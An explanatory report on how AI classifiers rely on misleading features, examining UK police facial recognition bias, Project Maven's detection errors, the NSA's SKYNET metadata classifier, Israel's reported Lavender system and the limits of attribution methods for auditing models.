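A false match in this system harms the person whose picture is in the database, not the person in the crime-scene image. The laboratory estimated who those people would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the false top candidates, compared with about 1% of the arrests it used. Asian men made up 27% of the false top candidates and about 7% of arrests, while White men made up 29% and 69%. In the laboratory's examples, the mix of people police search for could have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

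Using no threshold makes the list more even, but Grother points out that a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates has a false alarm rate of 100% when the person is not in the database. Catching those false alarms then depends on the people who look at the list.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold police use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the system returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the system reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, so police probably work in the range where results differ between the groups.

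In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold to reduce it. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

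In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The number of leads fell much more in practice, which means that most of the lost leads were wrong, that real crime-scene images score far lower than good photographs of volunteers, or both. The forces thought the system had become less useful, but they could not tell how useful the lost leads had been without knowing how many were correct.

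Few people outside the police knew about this. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton. Facial recognition software had matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Police held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage was clean-shaven, looked about ten years younger and resembled him only in having curly hair (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*).

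His account makes it plausible that the software relied on hair, a superficial feature. A high rate of false matches among Asian men would explain this one case equally well. Thames Valley Police admitted to Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the software, but a spokesperson said officers had based it on their own comparison of the two faces. If so, the officers either made the same mistake as the software or let its match influence them. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him before, in 2021.

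Britain is replacing the software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the replacement, from the company Idemia, reports that at some settings it can be highly accurate with no significant differences between groups. The setting also matters for live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), three of the 401 volunteers set off a false alert at a threshold of 55 with 180,000 faces on the list, which was too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups were significant.

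The Corsight system's recognition rate varied slightly more by camera location than by demographic group. It recognised 93% of the volunteers on the watchlist on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another day at Oxford Street, though all the filming took place on bright, sunny days. By group, the rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that could be due to chance.

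### Project Maven's early detections

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. Its models now supply detections to the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Most of what the public knows about Project Maven's mistakes comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg report and her 2026 book, *Project Maven*.

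The book relies on hundreds of interviews, many with people who built the system. In an excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) recalls spending almost a year trying to persuade the project's founding chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, to talk to her. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) finds her account even-handed but suggests that she may sometimes have received a curated view. If insiders slanted their accounts, they probably did so in the programme's favour, which makes the failures they admitted more credible.

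Maven sent its first models to Somalia at the end of 2017. The special forces there found them useless and disconnected them. Later, with a contractor's help, they began to get some value from detections of people and vehicles, but more than half of the detections were wrong. The early mistakes in the book include a model labelling clouds as school buses and trees as people.

A cloud has no wheels and isn't on a road, so a model that labels it a bus may be relying on a superficial feature, such as a pale, blocky shape. A simpler explanation is that the training data included too few clouds seen from above for the model to learn that they weren't vehicles. In either case, an analyst who looked at the picture could correct the label at once.

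The most often quoted figure comes from the 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts of the army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier finding that more than half the detections were wrong, because the two figures can measure different things. If 100 people appear in some footage and the software draws 150 boxes, 60 of them around people, it has found 60% of the people, but 60% of its boxes are wrong.

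An average like 60% also combines easy and hard cases. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, in which Maven scanned satellite pictures and flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A complete tank in a satellite picture is close to the easiest case for the software.

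### From desert to jungle

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, so their error rate more than doubled. In Afghanistan people had walked across dusty yellow ground, and in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. Moving to new sites also roughly doubled the error in the camera-trap experiment by Beery and colleagues, though those sites were all in one region.

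This fits a model that relies on the background better than any other public evidence on fielded military systems does. It doesn't prove that the models rely on the background, because three causes would produce the same fall. The models may have learned to pick out people by their contrast with pale ground, which is a shortcut. They may have had too few images of people among trees, which is under-representation. Or people in a jungle may be harder to see, for an analyst as well as for a model.

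Someone with access to the data could separate these causes. If analysts also did much worse on the Philippine footage, the scene itself would explain part of the drop in accuracy. If they did not, researchers could cut people out of the Afghan footage and paste them onto jungle, as Zhang and colleagues did with radar images of vehicles, to measure how much accuracy the model lost. The Pentagon may have run a similar test, but no results are public.

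The same review also mentions difficulties in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Snow changes the background, so it raises the same question as the jungle. A missing turret doesn't raise that question, because the turret is part of what makes a vehicle a tank, and a model that relies on it has learned a sensible feature. Training on pictures of wrecked tanks would help, but a commander might not want the system to propose a wreck as a target.

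Learning new conditions took a lot of data. According to the review, training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images. This requirement matters more now that Maven operates almost everywhere. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson described its move from the deserts of the war on terror to the South China Sea.

### Has Maven improved?

The accuracy figures are old for this field, and the newer public claims are mostly about speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS adds that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, and that Maven helped the United States strike more than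 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026.

None of this measures how often a detection is right. A team can process targets faster because its software finds them more accurately, or because it no longer has to copy data between eight or nine systems, a problem described by a Pentagon official quoted by CSIS. Image models have improved a great deal since 2020, so Maven's have probably improved too, but no published figures show by how much, or whether the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar terrain has narrowed.

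There is also evidence that these systems help. Kraus recounts a raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In Ukraine, from 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass on possible targets to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The reports of this work don't include the number of targets that were wrong.

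In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, but one member of its team wrote that the victims would still be alive if Google's withdrawal from the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone footage. A person detector might have prevented the deaths if the crew had missed civilians near the target, but not if they had mistaken a civilian for a fighter, because it could not have told the difference. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson that people who say such systems will save lives don't specify how.

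### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes Maven's role in the raid, drawing on Manson's book. While most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it.

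The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and people had to judge during a raid whether it was a threat. Nothing in the account suggests that the model labelled the people inside as fighters. Lavender, by contrast, is an Israeli system that reportedly rated individuals from data on their behaviour. As far as the public record goes, a learned feature did not cause the error at Barisha, so it is a poor example of misclassification by a machine.

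Barisha is a better example of the gap between detecting something and knowing what it is. Maven succeeded there in the same way as with the man in the bushes, by finding something that people had overlooked. If nobody had noticed the three men, the commander might have spared them. A more accurate detector would find more such vehicles, and if its users judge them no better than before, more civilians will come under attack.

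### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The same investigation, published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, also looks for Maven's effect across a whole campaign. Its headline makes the stronger claim, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The comparison covers Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 after training on thousands of hours of local drone footage.

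A rise in civilian deaths after that date could have several causes. Earlier in 2017 the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the air campaign grew. Doubling the number of strikes would double civilian deaths even without new software, if each strike were as dangerous to civilians as before. Looser rules can also make each strike more dangerous. Both changes happened within a year of Maven's arrival, so comparing deaths before and after can't separate their effects from Maven's.

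If, according to Manson's own reporting, the special forces in Somalia disconnected the first models because they were useless, those models can't have contributed to deaths while they were switched off. Maven's influence would have begun only when the troops started using it again, so the date of its arrival is the wrong place to divide the period.

Shabibi's more cautious statement, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend. Supporters of the programme have promised fewer civilian deaths, and the rise in deaths during the campaign does not support that promise. To say more, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven's detections and compare them with similar strikes that did not. That information is still classified, and until it is public, researchers can't tell from the Somali figures whether any model mislabelled a civilian or which feature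 it relied on.

### An old record at Minab

In a war where armed forces use AI, a strike can hit the wrong target without any mistake by a classifier. Reports trace the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, to an outdated database entry that described the site as it had once been. On that account, no image model mistook the school for a military building because of its shape or surroundings, and better training images would not have corrected the entry. Somebody who compared the entry with recent pictures might have noticed the error, and an accurate image model could help with such checks.

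Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of error, partly because Maven's software combines so many sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. An operator may see a detection from live video on the same map as a record that is years old, and both can mark a building as a target.

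## What happens when phone records and behaviour stand in for combatant status?

When fighters wear no uniform, an army has to infer who belongs to an armed group from what it can record about people, such as their calls, journeys and contacts. These are proxy features, like the prepaid phone cards and rifles in Bruun and Bo's examples for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Insurgents have reasons to use prepaid cards and carry rifles, but a proxy's value depends on how many other people do the same, which varies by place and even by month. A rule about armed men that worked in a spring test could fail in the hunting season, when more civilians carry rifles.

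### Labels that come from analysts

Armed groups don't publish lists of their members, so the positive examples in a training set are people whom analysts believed to be members. A model learns what those people have in common, including whatever drew the analysts' attention to them.

Suppose an armed group has 1,000 members, of whom 500 travel between cities and 500 stay in their villages. Analysts watch the main roads, so they identify 180 of the members who travel and only 20 of those who stay. Travellers therefore make up 90% of the members in the training set, although they are only half of the group. A model trained on this set will treat travel as a sign of membership, so it will miss most of the members who stay in their villages and flag civilians who travel a lot. It will still do well on members held out from the same data for testing, because 90% of those travel too.

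Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University describe the same difficulty in courts. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit violence, but the data record only arrests for violence. Each step between what someone measures and what they want to know adds error, and the errors may not be random. Identifying a suspected fighter can take three such steps, from a phone to its user, from the user to his contacts, and from the contacts to membership in an armed group. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

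### Men of military age

People used crude proxies for combatant status long before they had classifiers. In a signature strike, the attacker doesn't know who the targets are and picks them because their behaviour matches a pattern that analysts associate with militants. The United States carried out such strikes with drones in Pakistan and Yemen.

The best-known proxy from that campaign is "military-age male". In May 2012 the New York Times reported, citing Obama administration officials, that the government counted every military-age man killed in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. The government later denied this, saying in 2016 that it did not consider all such men near a target to be combatants.

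Used as a classifier, this rule would catch almost every fighter, because almost all fighters are men of that age. It would also catch about a quarter of everyone else. Adding a location, such as a house that a known militant visits, would narrow the group, but it would still include his brothers, his driver and his guests. The Times report concerned how officials counted the dead, not how they chose whom to attack. But counting this way can hide bad targeting choices, because it would record most of the people killed by mistake as combatants.

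### Seven phones and 55 million

SKYNET was a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. It analysed phone metadata (records of who called whom, when and from where) to find people in Pakistan who behaved like the couriers of al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015) revealed the programme, using presentations leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden.

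SKYNET used two kinds of proxies, one of which analysts chose themselves. A presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) lists these, including who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. It also lists often swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, and only receiving calls. All of these behaviours also have ordinary explanations. Traders travel between cities, relatives share handsets, and someone short of money may wait for others to call and pay.

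A classifier learned other proxies for combatant status from data. *SKYNET*, a presentation dated June 2012 that The Intercept published in 2015, describes 80 features for each phone, covering its user's daily pattern of life, social network and travel. The positive examples were seven phone number and SIM card pairs belonging to known couriers. For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption does little harm if couriers are very rare, since a random sample would contain hardly any.

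The analysts first averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each sort phones by a series of questions about their features. To test it, they held out one courier phone at a time, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the held-out phone scored.

The table uses the clearer copy of the results, which the American Civil Liberties Union published. The false-alarm rate is the share of supposedly innocent phones that score above a threshold set to miss half of the couriers. The last two columns come from a run on about 55 million phones and count those the NSA had already chosen for surveillance.

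| Method | False-alarm rate | Already under surveillance, top 500 | Already under surveillance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, seven courier phones | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with more phones from analysts' reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

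Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives 99,000 false positives, which is 0.18% of 55 million phones. A rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. Since al-Qaeda's leaders can't have had more than a small number of couriers, nearly everyone flagged at either rate would be innocent.

But 99,000 is an extrapolation, and nothing in the slides shows that the NSA treated that many people as suspects. The analysts looked at lists of the top 100 and top 500. The 99,000 figure estimates how badly the classifier would do if used alone at that threshold.

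False alarms would also fall unevenly. According to one slide, couriers travel more than typical Pakistani phone users, so people who travel for other reasons are more likely to resemble them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the 55 million phones belong to frequent travellers and that 90% of the 99,000 false alarms fall on them. Then about 8% of innocent frequent travellers would score above the threshold, compared with 0.02% of everyone else. The average false alarm rate over random phones hides this difference, just as average accuracy on Waterbirds hid the failures on waterbirds in front of land.

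The analysts found a milder version of this problem. Their first method looked fairly good in early experiments, but it did much worse when they compared the couriers' phones only with others that had also been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

### The argument over SKYNET's validation

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told reporters that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its estimate of the model's accuracy was worthless. He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The Carnegie Mellon notes also list SKYNET as a project that failed to cross-validate properly.

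The analysts left each courier's phone out of the training set when they tested on it. The slides don't describe doing the same for the 100,000 random phones. If the forest had already learned to classify those particular phones as innocent, it would score them low even when their users behaved like couriers, and the true false-alarm rate would be higher than 0.18%.

Holding out one phone for testing might not keep its owner's data out of training either. The slides count pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards, so a courier who swapped SIM cards could account for more than one pair. If two of the seven pairs belonged to one man, the random forest could learn his habits from one and recognise them in the other. The slides don't give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

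The small number of couriers is a problem, however carefully the analysts tested. Missing half of the seven means finding three or four. If the forest found three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share it would find among all such couriers runs from about 10% to 82%. Seven phones are also too few to represent the full range of courier behaviour, so the forest may have learned the habits of one network on one route.

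The lower rate of 0.008% is also open to question because of how the analysts found more positive examples. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They therefore chose the new examples partly by travel, which was also a main feature of the model they trained. This selection would have excluded a courier who rarely travelled, much as the villagers drop out in the invented armed group.

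Those reports might also have mentioned the seven known couriers, in which case the held-out phone could have been back in the training data under another label. The slides contain some evidence against this. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new phones. If any of the seven couriers had ranked first, the average would have been at least 1/7, so none did in either test. A phone that the forest had already seen with the label "courier" would probably have ranked higher.

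The strongest point in the NSA's favour is the run on 55 million phones. Of the 500 phones the model selected, 21 were already under surveillance, about 33 times the 0.64 expected from a random selection. The classifier had plainly learned something that surveillance targets have in common. But the people already under surveillance were not all couriers. The visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The model may therefore be reproducing the NSA's choice of whom to watch. The other 479 phones could belong to undiscovered couriers or to people who travel for work, and the slides don't show which.

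Responding to the criticism, Jim Treinen, a vice-president of the security company ProtectWise, said the algorithm was probably advisory and that he would expect, or at least hope, that analysts made the final decisions. The slides partly support him, since they include a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports, and they list the courier models as one of many analyses. The Carnegie Mellon notes go further than the slides, describing SKYNET as a project for deciding whom to kill with drones.

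Metadata played a part in American strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Statewatch's *USA* summarises a report that the agency's analysis of electronic surveillance was the primary method of locating targets for drone strikes. But locating someone is different from deciding that he is a target, and neither statement mentions SKYNET. The slides are from 2011 and 2012, and the NSA has declined to answer questions about how it used the results.

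### The journalist with the courier's travel pattern

The slides name Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as an example of what SKYNET could do. The phone with the highest score among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. The slide about him labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also records that he works for Al Jazeera. It doesn't give the phone's rank among all 55 million.

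Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, which required contact with the people the NSA was looking for. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating such newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Files from bin Laden's compound support his denial. They show al-Qaeda members treating Zaidan as a journalist they were comfortable with, and bin Laden worrying that the Americans might follow reporters like him.

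If Zaidan's account is true, the classifier measured his behaviour correctly, and the error was to take that behaviour as a sign of membership, so more accurate phone records would not have helped. A feature that separates journalists from couriers, such as published interviews, would have been useful, but the behaviours in the slides include nothing like that.

He was apparently under suspicion before SKYNET scored him, because he already had a number in the government's watchlist database. The basis for that designation was still unclear later that month, when The Intercept (2015) published an interview with him. The NSA's analysts could easily have taken the watchlist entry and the high score as confirming each other. But both may have come from the same contacts with al-Qaeda, which would make them one piece of evidence counted twice.

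### Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), describes a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify people as targets in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The system, also called Lavender, is much closer to the act of killing than anything in the SKYNET slides, but the evidence is testimony, and nobody has published the system's own documents.

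International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that, according to the officers, the army fed Lavender information about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the system learned the operatives' characteristics, searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and rated each person's likelihood of being an operative from 1 to 100.

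The full list of Lavender's inputs isn't public. Abraham takes examples from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, argued for a machine of this kind. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In peacetime these features might help distinguish militants from civilians. After the war began, hundreds of thousands of civilians fled their homes, and many lost, shared or replaced phones. If the model still used such features, the war itself would have made ordinary people look more like the operatives in its training data. This is an inference, because the public accounts don't show how heavily Lavender weighted these features or whether the army adjusted it.

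The training labels were also doubtful. According to Fortune (2024), the training data included civil defence workers, who in Gaza include firefighters and rescue crews. An officer told Abraham that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a model trained on the government's civilian employees could learn to recognise people who work for it. Those people call each other, share offices and know some fighters. A test against the same labels would count a high score for a rescue worker as correct.

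The army could also change how many people the system flagged. In testimony quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an officer put the peak at 37,000, but said the number changed constantly with "where you set the bar". When the definition of an operative was broader, he said, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the training examples less closely. If the definition is broadened, the resemblance itself means something different, so even someone with a top score may never have fought.

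Abraham reports that the system also sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. These mistakes came from faulty record linkage, the matching of entries in different databases to the same person, rather than from learned features. Better training examples wouldn't prevent them, because a model could apply a sensible rule to the wrong person's records.

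### What the 10% error rate measures

Abraham reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred of its targets and found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 3,700 of 37,000 people.

This rate and SKYNET's 0.18% measure different things. Lavender's is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, whereas SKYNET's is the share of innocent people whom the system would flag. The 3,700 people Lavender wrongly flagged are about 0.16% of Gaza's population, so by SKYNET's measure the two systems would look nearly the same. The difference is that members of armed groups are far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers are in Pakistan.

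With a sample of 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, which matters far less than what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which isn't the same as being a fighter. If one in ten of the people they approved was a police officer or a rescue worker with no military role, the share of flagged people who were not fighters would be 19% instead of 10%. The sample is also weak evidence about later periods if the army lowered the threshold or broadened the definition afterwards.

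Officers could have caught some of these errors before a strike. But Longreads (2024) quotes testimony that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm it was a man, and were not required to examine the raw intelligence or why the system had flagged him. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

Checking that a target is male would catch errors only if the system wrongly flagged many women. If it had learned from its training data that operatives are men, nearly all of its false positives would be men and would pass the check. The officers were in effect using sex as a proxy for combatant status, which the system was probably already doing. To catch a misidentified policeman, they would have needed information from outside the model, such as where he worked and what he had been doing.

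The same investigations also described "Where's Daddy?", a system that, according to The Conversation, alerted the army when people flagged by Lavender returned home, often to their families. An attack based on a wrong label could therefore kill a household. If the tracked phone had changed hands, the attack could also hit the wrong house.

The Israeli army rejects this account, stating that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it is lawful. Some of the disagreement could be about wording, since officers might treat a ranked database as a list of targets even if its designers did not intend that. But the army's claim about independent examination contradicts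 the testimony about 20-second checks. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they are detailed and describe failures in the officers' own work. However, the officers are anonymous, and settling the dispute would require records of what each analyst examined and for how long.

A later article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the American military academy West Point, cites whistleblowers who said that face recognition had flagged civilians in Gaza as wanted Hamas militants, and that Israeli forces had arrested and interrogated them. It also cites a New York Times report that Unit 8200 used tools such as Google Photos to pick out faces in crowds and in grainy drone footage. These errors are more like the false matches in British police searches than like Lavender's errors, and a released detainee can at least dispute the match.

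### When the output becomes a label

A targeting system's mistakes can become its training data. Suppose a training set holds 100 real members of an armed group, and 50 of them swap SIM cards often. The model relies on that habit and flags 100 new people who all swap SIM cards. Of these, 40 are members and 60 are civilians. The army kills all 100 and records them as fighters. If the developers add those records to the training set, it will hold 200 people labelled as fighters, of whom 75% swap SIM cards, and 30% of the labels will be wrong. The next model will rely on the habit more heavily. When tested on these labels, it will also seem to find more fighters than the first model did, although swapping SIM cards is no better a sign of membership than before.

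Public evidence supports one part of this loop, the recording of the dead as fighters. The 2012 report on the American count of military-age men describes such a practice, though the government disputed it. In August 2025 the Guardian and Israeli journalists jointly reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by that month. An intelligence source told the reporters that people became terrorists in the army's reports after they died. The army disputed the figures.

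If those figures are right, the number of civilians who enter the loop as fighters would depend on which record the developers used. Soldiers' own tallies would bring in many. A database that requires a name and a prior file would bring in fewer, but it would still include any civilian whose file was already wrong.

The claim that those records entered either system's training set is an inference. The positive examples in the SKYNET slides came from known couriers and analysts' reports, and strike results don't appear in the slides. Public accounts of Lavender describe training on known operatives but don't explain how each was identified.

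The SKYNET slides document a milder feedback loop that needs no deaths. Analysts were to study the contacts and meeting places of suspicious phones and then "repeat procedure with resulting selectors", meaning the phones found in the first round. Being one or two calls away from an existing suspect also counted as unusual behaviour, so each suspect made others look suspicious, including relatives and colleagues. Because the analysts gathered extra training examples from reports containing the word "courier", a report prompted by one of SKYNET's own false alarms could have supplied a label for the next version. There is no record of whether this happened. Someone with access to such a training set could check by comparing dates and counting how many people were labelled only after the system had flagged them or a strike had killed them.

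## Can an auditor find out which features a model relies on?

SKYNET's random forest used 80 features, but knowing that doesn't reveal which of them drove its scores. An image classifier is even harder to examine, because its input is a grid of pixels and nobody has listed its features. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model for its buyer, its users or the public, can inspect the model's internal numbers, run a program that explains its outputs, or change an input and see how the output changes. Researchers have tried all three methods on models with known shortcuts. The methods are much better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at finding an unsuspected one.

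### Why the model's internals don't settle it

A network such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and none is labelled with the feature it helps detect. One unit may respond to vests, car tyres and deep shadow, and the response to vests may involve hundreds of units. So an auditor can't find out how much the model relies on vests by looking up a single weight.

Auditors can often show that a network's internal activity contains particular information, for instance by training a small model to extract it. But the network's output may not depend on that information. A network might represent vests because they help it find people in a picture, but not use them to classify those people as armed or unarmed.

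Similarly, a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from a collection of sentence pairs, in which a model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a model trained on the collection relies on the word.

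Correlated cues can also replace one another. Suppose the fighters in the training images wear both dark vests and dark boots, and the model outputs "fighter" when it detects either. An auditor who edits out only one of them sees no change, because the other is still there, and has to remove both to discover the reliance. With ten suspected cues, there are 1,023 combinations to try. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows this problem in decision trees that classified product reviews. A method that removed words one at a time did badly at identifying the words the trees used, because removing a single word often had no effect.

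### Explaining one picture at a time

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that drove the model's output, according to some formula. The simplest formula is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, instead hides random parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each part a weight.

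Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Before seeing explanations of the answers, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

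This is the best-known evidence that attribution maps help, but the test was easy. Snow is bright, fills much of the picture and has an everyday name, and the students could already have guessed its role from the two mistakes. They also answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Since they judged only a bad classifier, the result doesn't show how often explanations would make people distrust a good one.

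Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an auditor's task, because the misleading cues were there by accident. Two text classifiers had learned to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first relied heavily on names and header lines, and it scored 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The second, trained after people had removed many of these cues, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first, even though it did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two were good at choosing the second, although they weren't experts in machine learning.

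### Maps that ignore the model

A saliency map can look convincing because it follows the outlines in a picture, whether or not the model relies on them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether maps depend on what a model has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the map again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained the network should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of its training examples but could only guess about new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

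Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map after the researchers had randomised every layer. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

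The values in the Integrated Gradients map changed as soon as the network's top layer was randomized, with positive values turning negative and negative values turning positive. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a randomized network for a real explanation.

A method that fails these tests may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each picture contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object and passed a modified version of the test. An auditor would therefore do well to test a method on images that resemble those the classifier will process and contain a cue whose role is known.

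### When nobody suspects the cue

The students in the husky study saw pictures with snow in them, but an auditor who doesn't know about a shortcut may never examine an image that contains it. To measure how much this matters, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

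To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model then put more than 85% of these images in the signal's class, they counted it as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class, they counted the model as normal.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the signal. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps of models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. So the maps pointed to a visible tag when the image contained one, but no method reliably revealed the blur.

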